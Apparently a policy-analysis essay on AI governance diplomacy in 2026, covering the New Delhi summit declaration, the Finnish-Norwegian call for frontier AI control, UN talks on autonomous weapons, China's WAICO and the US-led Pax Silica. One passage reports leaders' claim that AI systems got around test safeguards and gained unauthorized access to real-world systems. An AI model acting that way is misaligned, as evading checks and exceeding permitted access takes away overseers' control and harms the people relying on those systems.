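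India has the strongest claim to have followed its own priorities. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an account of the New Delhi meeting, describes a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and an Indian ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. The declaration's sections on affordable computing, reskilling, science and energy use fit that description, as does India's later request that the UN panel give benefits as much attention as risks.

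This explanation accounts well for what the hosts added, but less well for the missing word "safe". Adding development aims did not require removing it, since the Paris declaration was also full of such aims and still contained the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States had itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution with that phrase in its title in March 2024. The phrase then disappeared from two texts whose hosts had rather different aims. Both texts needed American agreement after the American position had changed.

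Britain had agreed to safety language at two summits, but in February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At least one other government was also coming to prefer the word "security".

Nine days before the Indian declaration's date, an EU working party received a "revised" draft (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Its passage on security already matched the final version word for word, so nobody softened that passage at the summit. Any American request to change it would have come before that draft, and there is no public sign of a threat. The United States may not have needed to make one, because India had seen it refuse to sign in Paris a year before.

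Most likely, India's priorities determined most of the subject matter, and the wish for an American signature helped determine the vocabulary and the repeated assurances that everything was voluntary. The influence of the American signature is inferred from the wording and timing, and an earlier draft without the word "safe" would weaken that inference considerably.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris in 2025. It had objected to gaps on global governance and national security, but the Indian text covers global governance even less and does not address national security threats at all. Perhaps Britain refused in Paris to stay close to the United States, despite the denial, or perhaps the Indian text contained so little that no official could find a reason to object.

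India gave up little by softening the wording to win the American signature, since stronger wording would not have bound anyone either. India also gained little from the signature, because the declaration required no change in American policy.

### Firmer wording, fewer signatures

In September 2026 Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre tried the opposite approach, launching a statement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) prints the statement in full and lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some news reports mistakenly counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed,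 and the Commission is not a country.

Its wording is much more direct than New Delhi's. The leaders write that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards on their tests and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They call on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They say governments should share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

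This language is firmer, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds. The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory for all of them. The leaders also did not ask for slower development, even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for it earlier that month, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out.

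The organisers adjusted the text with absent governments in mind. Stubb himself preferred a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of an interview with Politico, reports that he left the body's form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. This was a concession to a country that had not signed and has still not indicated that it will.

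The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were all absent from the launch. Washington's reasons are fairly clear. After meeting Xi Jinping that week, Trump agreed to a hotline for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents but ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Changing the wording would not answer that objection, because it concerns the American lead in AI and would apply to almost any shared control.

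China's ambassador, Fu Cong, by contrast, told the Security Council the same week that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China therefore accepts UN oversight in principle but still did not sign. A consensus-based framework would give it a say over every rule, whereas the statement, written in Helsinki and Oslo, did not.

Without those two countries, the leaders were asking for tests of models that companies mostly build outside their jurisdiction. Among the signatories, only the European Commission can compel the largest developers to do anything, and it already had that power. The organisers kept the demand in plain words that other governments can still endorse. Within a week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards.

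Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies, would take up the subject. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month, may do so. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree on an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says he will need American and Chinese approval for the pact. One person familiar with the British discussions instead described something close to a coalition of the willing, which would not need approval from either country.

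## Military AI: refusing to sign and blocking by consensus

India softened its summit declaration, and 87 countries signed it. About two weeks earlier, the organisers of a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, had offered a more specific text, which most of the governments present did not sign.

### A Coruña: more concrete wording, fewer signatures

At the previous summit in this series, known as REAIM, held in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. On 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed its successor, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

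The text has 20 principles. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a cautious defence ministry could share very little.

The Netherlands signed, and its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In that game, two players do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. A government that restricts its own military AI likewise fears falling behind an adversary that doesn't. Brekelmans concluded that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

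The dilemma explains why a government would refuse a binding limit on its weapons better than it explains what happened at A Coruña, where the text bound nobody and an army that tests its systems and trains its operators is not obviously weaker for it. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, gave a reason that fits better, which is that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal commitment. A vague text is compatible with almost anything an army already does, but parliaments, allies and journalists can check an army's practice against a principle about testing or oversight.

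Politics also reduced the number of signatures. Several delegates said countries were hesitant to sign joint agreements because of tension between the United States and Europe, which is unrelated to the principles. The American government had also changed since Seoul, and the new one was rejecting most texts of this kind. The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 therefore overstates the effect of the firmer wording, and the later rise to 45 narrows the gap. As in Paris, there is no public sign that the powers that did not sign asked for a change in return for signing.

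### Why a state with a veto stays

A government that disliked the A Coruña text could only refuse to sign it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a text there.

States adopted the convention in 1980 and have attached protocols to it on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Since 2014 its parties, now 128, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if the pilot makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

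Because the parties decide by consensus, an opponent of new rules gains far more by staying and objecting than by leaving. If Russia left, the other 127 parties could adopt a protocol without it. In the bargaining model, the veto makes staying so valuable that a threat to leave would be hard to believe. The opponents have instead praised the convention. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the convention was the best possible platform and that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive". The United States, India and Israel also wanted to keep the work there.

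A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, but opponents may block it anyway because a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries that stay out. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). India's delegate seemed to have this effect in mind in September when he asked the parties to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies".

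Blocking was already routine by then. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main obstacles to treaty talks, according to *Killer Robots* (2021), a statement by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. The parties agreed only to spend ten days of 2022 considering proposals. In 2023 they gave their group of government experts the more definite task of formulating "elements of an instrument" by consensus by the end of 2026, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. Support for a treaty grew. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law. By August 2026 there were 130, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

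### What the experts cut in September

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a draft since 2024. At the March session, the number of states ready to negotiate from that draft rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

The text the group adopted on the final Friday was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also narrowed the text's legal scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war. According to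 RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on edits and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

A few days later, several governments described the same losses without naming who was responsible. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

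The objectors had leverage because the experts' mandate was running out, and without consensus the experts would have had no agreed text after three years of work. No state's membership was in question, so the majority made a concession to keep the objectors' consent. In return, the majority got a document that both Russia and the United States had accepted. The document describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the parties had never agreed on before. It requires control and human judgment to comply with the law, and it affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Most supporters of a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations.

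### The October vote

In October the supporters took their case to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority vote. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

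Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that an earlier resolution passed the full Assembly in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, and that the United States did not vote against it. Since then, the American government has changed and the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2025 text had asked the parties only to finish their list of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

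The October vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but it could not start negotiations under the convention. Four of the five governments that voted no (all but North Korea) are parties to the convention, so any one of them could block consensus at the November conference despite the 163 votes in favor.

### Five days in November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November but stopped before noon because Russia blocked the agenda. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, although its delegate promised the country's "full, positive and constructive support". Six hours later, the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution in private.

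*CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure at the 2024 annual meeting unless the parties restricted observers, which forced the parties to meet informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate because its president had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. In September 2026, Russia let the preparatory meeting go ahead on condition that observers kept to their specialities and did not accuse any state of anything, but said this set no precedent for November.

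Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to escape criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia had come close to saying so in September, when its delegate complained about "accusatory, politicized statements" that observers had made in 2022 and 2023. The obstruction did reduce scrutiny, because the conference never carried out its planned five-yearly review of how parties implement the existing protocols. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed by this, given the rising number of conflicts and civilian casualties.

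States' positions on autonomous weapons were far apart. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted to finish within a year. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules on a short timetable. The United States offered five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

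Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). The government experts have two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and they will also recommend whether it should be binding. Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language accounts also give the word as "elaborate".

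Diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the American delegates had sought consensus, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The outcome partly supports this. The United States gave up three of its five years and left open a binding protocol. The seven sponsors gave up their one-year deadline, the word "negotiate" and any assurance that the result will be law. Russia gave up very little, since it can object again in 2028.

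Every state has the same veto, but the consensus rule favors the side that prefers the existing situation. If talks fail, that situation continues, which is roughly what Russia wants. Brazil could also have blocked the compromise, but it would then have had no mandate at all.

### Where China, Britain, France and Germany stood

Press reports disagree about four countries whose participation would matter greatly to any treaty. Before the conference, WGCU listed France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Afterwards, Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, both repeating The Guardian's reporting, listed Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law and described China as supporting a new protocol or open to one.

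The countries' own statements, most of them from the September transcript, are more guarded than either version. Germany's foreign ministry restated its position in November, according to *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, HeadTopics' copy of an article from the German news site heise.

| Country | Press accounts | Its own statements and votes |
|---|---|---|
| China | Supportive of a protocol or open to one (Antena 3) | Supports developing rules under the convention and wants a mandate acceptable to all; abstained in October |
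| Britain | Against a binding law (Antena 3) | Wants a new mandate with broad support, under the convention; did not call for binding rules |
| France | For binding rules (WGCU); against (Antena 3) | Said the mandate could be for negotiating an instrument, but would accept another that wins consensus |
| Germany | For binding rules (WGCU); against (Antena 3) | Ready to negotiate a binding protocol that can win consensus, but does not rule out another mandate |

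France and Germany were willing to negotiate a treaty but did not insist on one, so a reporter who asked about their first choice and one who asked what they would settle for could get opposite answers. Calling them opponents of a treaty is still misleading. Both also sponsored a joint working paper in November 2025 with Brazil, Ireland and other treaty supporters, while Britain and China did not (United Nations, 2025). Britain comes closest to the position The Guardian reported for it, though its September statement did not reject binding rules.

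China's formula is compatible with nearly any outcome. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China as a supporter of new law, but only of a ban on using the weapons, which would leave China free to develop them. As long as Russia and the United States object to a protocol, China can sound open to one without deciding whether it wants it.

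### Taking the talks elsewhere

The consensus rule removes opponents' reason to leave but gives supporters one. Supporters can try forum shifting, which means moving an issue to another existing body or a new one whose rules suit them better.

Countries that had lost patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated the Ottawa Convention on landmines outside the UN, and a similar group negotiated a treaty on cluster munitions the same way in 2008. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) proposed following these examples or going through the General Assembly, which had started the negotiations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In May 2025, officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons.

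Supporters could also stay within the convention and use its Article 8. According to Stop Killer Robots, any state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Panama suggested exploring this route in September, and a working paper from Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore included it among its options. But opponents could also attend such a conference and would presumably demand consensus there too.

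In principle, the supporters have a credible threat. They have the votes, a text to start from and two precedents. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch also said in November that states can agree on treaties in 15 months.

Governments' behaviour makes the threat to move the talks less convincing. Campaigners called for a separate process in 2021 and again in 2022, but governments kept the talks within the convention. Those who raised the idea in November were mostly observers and former military officials, according to Cyprus Mail. Few governments have gone further than Brazil, which said in September that the convention was the best path but that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". South Africa, which also wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions. The 66 parties ready to negotiate are also a weaker majority than they look, because governments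 with France's attitude would probably hesitate to do so over American and Russian objections.

The opponents still have reason to take the possibility of a new forum seriously, because they would lose their veto there. This may be one reason Russia and the United States accepted a two-year mandate that leaves a binding protocol possible. But the American move from five years to two could equally have been ordinary bargaining, and governments were also under pressure from the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and the pope. The compromise makes an early departure less likely, because a government that was considering another forum can now reasonably wait until 2028 to see what the experts produce.

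### A treaty without the main military powers

Whether supporters should carry out the threat depends on what a treaty would achieve if the countries that build most of these weapons stayed out. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have significant capabilities. Diplomats said much the same in 2021 (Anews, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*). Campaigners reply that landmines and cluster munitions are now practically outlawed worldwide.

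That reply goes too far. The change in American practice is evidence that a treaty can influence a country outside it, but the Ottawa Convention's influence has weakened under pressure. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to restrict by treaty than mines. Armies could give up anti-personnel mines because they had other ways to do the same job, but they expect autonomy to become more valuable. A treaty that works by shaming violators also needs someone to show that a violation took place. A mine is easy to recognise, but a drone that chooses its own target may look identical to one under a pilot's control. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in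 a given attack.

The treaty could do more among its own members. If Germany, France and Italy joined, their arms manufacturers would have to comply, as would anyone who wanted to sell to their armed forces. Members could also agree to control sales to armed groups and criminals. The UN human rights office expects these groups to acquire autonomous weapons unless states prohibit them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on AI risks, points out that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build. A hundred governments that policed their own manufacturers and dealers could slow that trade without Russian or American consent, but they could do little to protect civilians in a war that Russia is fighting.

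The strongest argument for waiting is that the experts might still produce a protocol the main powers accept, as the convention's parties did with blinding lasers in 1995. But states agreed to that ban before armies relied on the weapon. Autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield, and by 2028 the governments that now object to limits will probably have more of these weapons to give up.

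## Rival organisations: China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have talked for years about moving to a new forum, but they haven't created one. China and the United States have each set up a new body for AI since December 2025. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a formal organisation with a founding treaty. The US-led Pax Silica is a looser alliance that deals with the supply chains behind AI.

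### When a new body makes a threat stronger

A government that founds its own body has somewhere to go if it falls out with the old one. In the bargaining model this raises O, the outside option. The earlier example gave the rival's benefit only to members that left, but states can often belong to both bodies. If the rival is worth R to a member whether it stays or goes, the threat to leave is credible if

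(O + R) − K > S + R

R cancels out. With the earlier numbers (S = 6, O = 8, K = 1) and R = 2, leaving nets 9 and staying nets 8, so the member gains 1 by leaving, as it did before the rival opened.

A rival organisation with open membership can still make leaving an older body more attractive if it does the same work. A state that stays gains little from the rival because it already gets the same benefit from the older body, while a state that leaves gains the full benefit. The founder can also reward only states that quit the older body or resist its rules. The effect of WAICO and Pax Silica on other bodies therefore depends on whether they do the same work as the UN or the EU, and whether they make states choose between them.

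### From a proposal to 38 signatories

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at China's annual World AI Conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an emerging AI "monopoly". Tanner and colleagues note that President Xi Jinping promoted the idea in autumn 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

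Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

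The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country had joined WAICO. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference that opened the day after the ceremony, so many governments were evidently happy to attend without signing.

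The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia has accepted it too. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and Russia's decree of acceptance, so the date may apply only to the decree. Members have held a first meeting, in Beijing.

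### Whether WAICO will assess safety

The agreement commits the organisation to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but the functions listed so far have little to do with checking whether AI is safe. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru adds sharing technology, aligning national strategies, and joint research and education. Neither list includes testing a model, inspecting a developer or publishing findings about a member.

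Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at the Beijing meeting, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Such a department could draft guidance, but it would need access to models to assess them. China is the only member with leading AI developers, so a WAICO inspectorate would mostly inspect Chinese companies, and China has little reason to build one.

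China has taken at least one project on testing to a UN agency rather than to WAICO. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool methods and benchmarks for evaluating models at an International Telecommunication Union summit in July, a week before the signing in Shanghai. This choice of venue suggests that China doesn't want WAICO to replace the UN in assessing AI.

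### Leaving, hedging or gaining weight

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to developing countries. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says the organisation responds to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in October that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, and that global governance cannot become fairer unless poorer countries gain it (Kurir's Serbian report *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*). Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

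China has pursued the same aim inside the UN. According to the United Nations, China backed the scientific panel in February 2026 and asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Most governments appear to share this priority. The written consultations before the Global Dialogue in Geneva drew more than 1,500 submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. China therefore didn't have to persuade most governments to put another issue ahead of safety, because they already did.

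UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He is unlikely to have attended if he had considered it an attack on the UN. But he also had reason to be polite, because China supports his work on AI and the United States opposes much of it.

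Critics see a contest for influence. Outlook Business describes WAICO as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules, and Tanner and colleagues say China wants to build an alternative institutional structure. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without having any authority over them. For example, a ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai, builds its services on Chinese models and adopts standards that WAICO has harmonised will tend to treat Chinese practice as normal.

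Both accounts can be true, and neither suggests that China is about to leave the UN. China has a Security Council veto and a large group of sympathetic developing countries there, so S is very high. Klerk.ru reports that the WAICO agreement also keeps the UN as the central platform for governing AI.

The evidence fits a Chinese attempt to gain influence inside the UN somewhat better than a hedge against the UN process failing. WAICO's 38 signatories hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. If they agree on positions before the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, China will have a voting bloc. WAICO would also be a useful fallback if the UN's work on AI stalled, so China may not have had to choose between the two aims. If China sent junior officials to the UN Dialogue, or had WAICO publish its own scientific assessment, that would be a much better sign of a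 break with the UN.

China has also invited its competitors to join WAICO. It asked the European Commission in October, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani outlet relaying the Brussels publication Rapporteur. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in November. China risks little by inviting governments that will almost certainly decline, but the invitations suggest that it does not want to keep the organisation exclusive.

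### Pax Silica: from supply chains to a wider pact

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. It aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, metals that many electronic components need. At a second summit, in Washington in June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. This brought the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

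At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement competes more directly with the UN and the AI summits than the supply-chain declaration does, because it concerns how governments should treat AI. The United States now had its own text to offer, four months after losing the vote on the UN panel.

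In November the administration tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact and wanted partners to endorse it in San Francisco on the 15th. EU governments raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The dispute over the term probably stems from President Trump's proposal in September to rename AI. The EU's AI Act applies to "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", so it could be unclear which products a promise about superintelligence covered.

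Europeans had reason to worry about their freedom to regulate. In November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied any cut in the 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU laws on digital markets and online services. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, called this "blackmail", according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Thrown under the omnibus*. After that, a loosely worded promise to cooperate on economic security could look like another chance for the US to make the same demand.

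Euronews published its report three days before the planned endorsement, so it doesn't show whether the Americans changed the text or which governments signed it. The EU had joined in June, and its governments were now objecting from the inside, which Hirschman calls voice, but their objections did not amount to a threat to leave.

### Chips, models and training as rewards

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Because it controls a scarce product, it can reward partners as well as punish rivals. On 1 July 2026 the State Department invited applications to a new Pax Fund and said it expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. The awards will fund a digital platform that verifies where goods come from and who is shipping them, so that semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals clear customs faster. A pilot begins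 in Panama, which had joined Pax Silica the week before, and other members may follow if it works.

Faster customs clearance is a modest benefit because it helps a country receive chips it has already bought but doesn't entitle it to buy more. A promise of export licences would be far more valuable, and a government that depended on them would hesitate to impose rules that Washington disliked.

Access to models could serve the same purpose, but the United States has become a less dependable supplier by its own actions. Cameron Kerry argued in July, in an article listed by Tanner and colleagues, that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI. A government that might lose access to a model at short notice has good reason to keep a second supplier, and China wants to be that supplier. At the conference where Xi promoted WAICO, China's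 Huawei displayed a system that links many chips to train large models.

China's rewards are even less exclusive than the American ones. Anyone can download an open-source model, whether or not their government has signed an agreement, and Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general. A government can also accept both sets of benefits, as Kazakhstan has shown. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president said WAICO could become a leading international institution. For Kazakhstan, R is the same whether or not it also works with the UN.

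### Whether either has drawn states away

A rival organisation can weaken an inspection body even if it carries out no inspections itself. It can take up the time of officials in small ministries. Togo and Dominica, for example, are both WAICO signatories and can staff only so many AI meetings. It can also give a government something to point to when critics ask what it is doing about AI. A country that founds such an organisation and has its own group of partners can also bear isolation elsewhere more easily.

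So far there is little evidence of such a shift. No government is known to have quit a UN or European process on AI after joining either body. Joining Pax Silica also did not stop Germany and the European Commission from publicly supporting safety measures. They joined in June, and in September they signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which the United States did not sign.

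Some of what looks like defection began before the rival organisations could have caused it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed. The United States also opposed UN work on AI before then, and Russia was obstructing the weapons talks long before it joined WAICO. Georgia, a WAICO member, signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024 and has not ratified it, but the Dutch Treaty Database shows that no other country has either.

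The absence of defections is weak reassurance because WAICO is less than five months old. All 193 UN members took part in the Geneva Dialogue, but that was ten days before the Shanghai signing. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will be the first chance to see whether WAICO's members send smaller or more junior delegations, or arrive with a common position. Governments could shift funding sooner and less visibly. The UN panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, and a government could spend that money on a programme in Shanghai instead without announcing that it had withdrawn support from the panel.

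Direct talks between China and the United States may eventually matter more than either organisation. The two countries announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September, according to The Business Times. They dominate AI development, and if they settle safety questions in private, other governments will be left out of the talks, whichever organisations they have joined.

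## Technical standards bodies: walkouts, exclusions and boycotts

China's new organisation, WAICO, is supposed to harmonise technical standards for AI, but ISO, IEC and the ITU already write such standards. China has quarrelled with the older bodies before without leaving them. A delegation that walks out of a standards meeting has little leverage, because the others can finish the standard without it.

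### How a standard is made

At ISO and IEC, a national standards body proposes a new standard and the other members vote on whether to start work. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it as comments come in. The group makes most of the technical choices at this stage, so a company with an engineer in the group can influence a standard long before countries vote on the draft.

The national bodies then vote on the full draft. At ISO it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Countries that vote no must give reasons, and a further meeting is held to try to resolve their objections. A proposer that already has a finished text can ask for a fast track, which skips most of the drafting and sends the text straight to the national vote.

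Standards bodies say they work by consensus, but they define it less strictly than the weapons talks do. They require that no important group keeps opposing a substantial point, but they don't require unanimity. ISO also doesn't count abstentions, so a country that stays away doesn't block anything.

A standard can become a condition of trade. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A manufacturer that took no part in the drafting may then have to redesign its products or lose sales. In a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department warned that if American companies do not take part in drafting, foreign competitors will write the benchmarks that American products have to meet.

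### China's wireless standard, 2004–2009

In the early 2000s, two schemes competed to replace the weak security of wireless networks. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering association based in New York, wrote 802.11i, commonly known as WPA2. China developed WAPI and planned to require it in wireless equipment sold there. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to a slide presentation by Ellinger (2006). The United States objected, and Secretary of State Colin Powell intervened personally before the two governments reached a truce in 2004 (Updegrove 2006, *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)*). China postponed the requirement.

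China also wanted ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI as an international standard. Adoption would have helped China defend its domestic WAPI rule, since other governments find it harder to attack a technical rule as protectionist when it follows an international standard.

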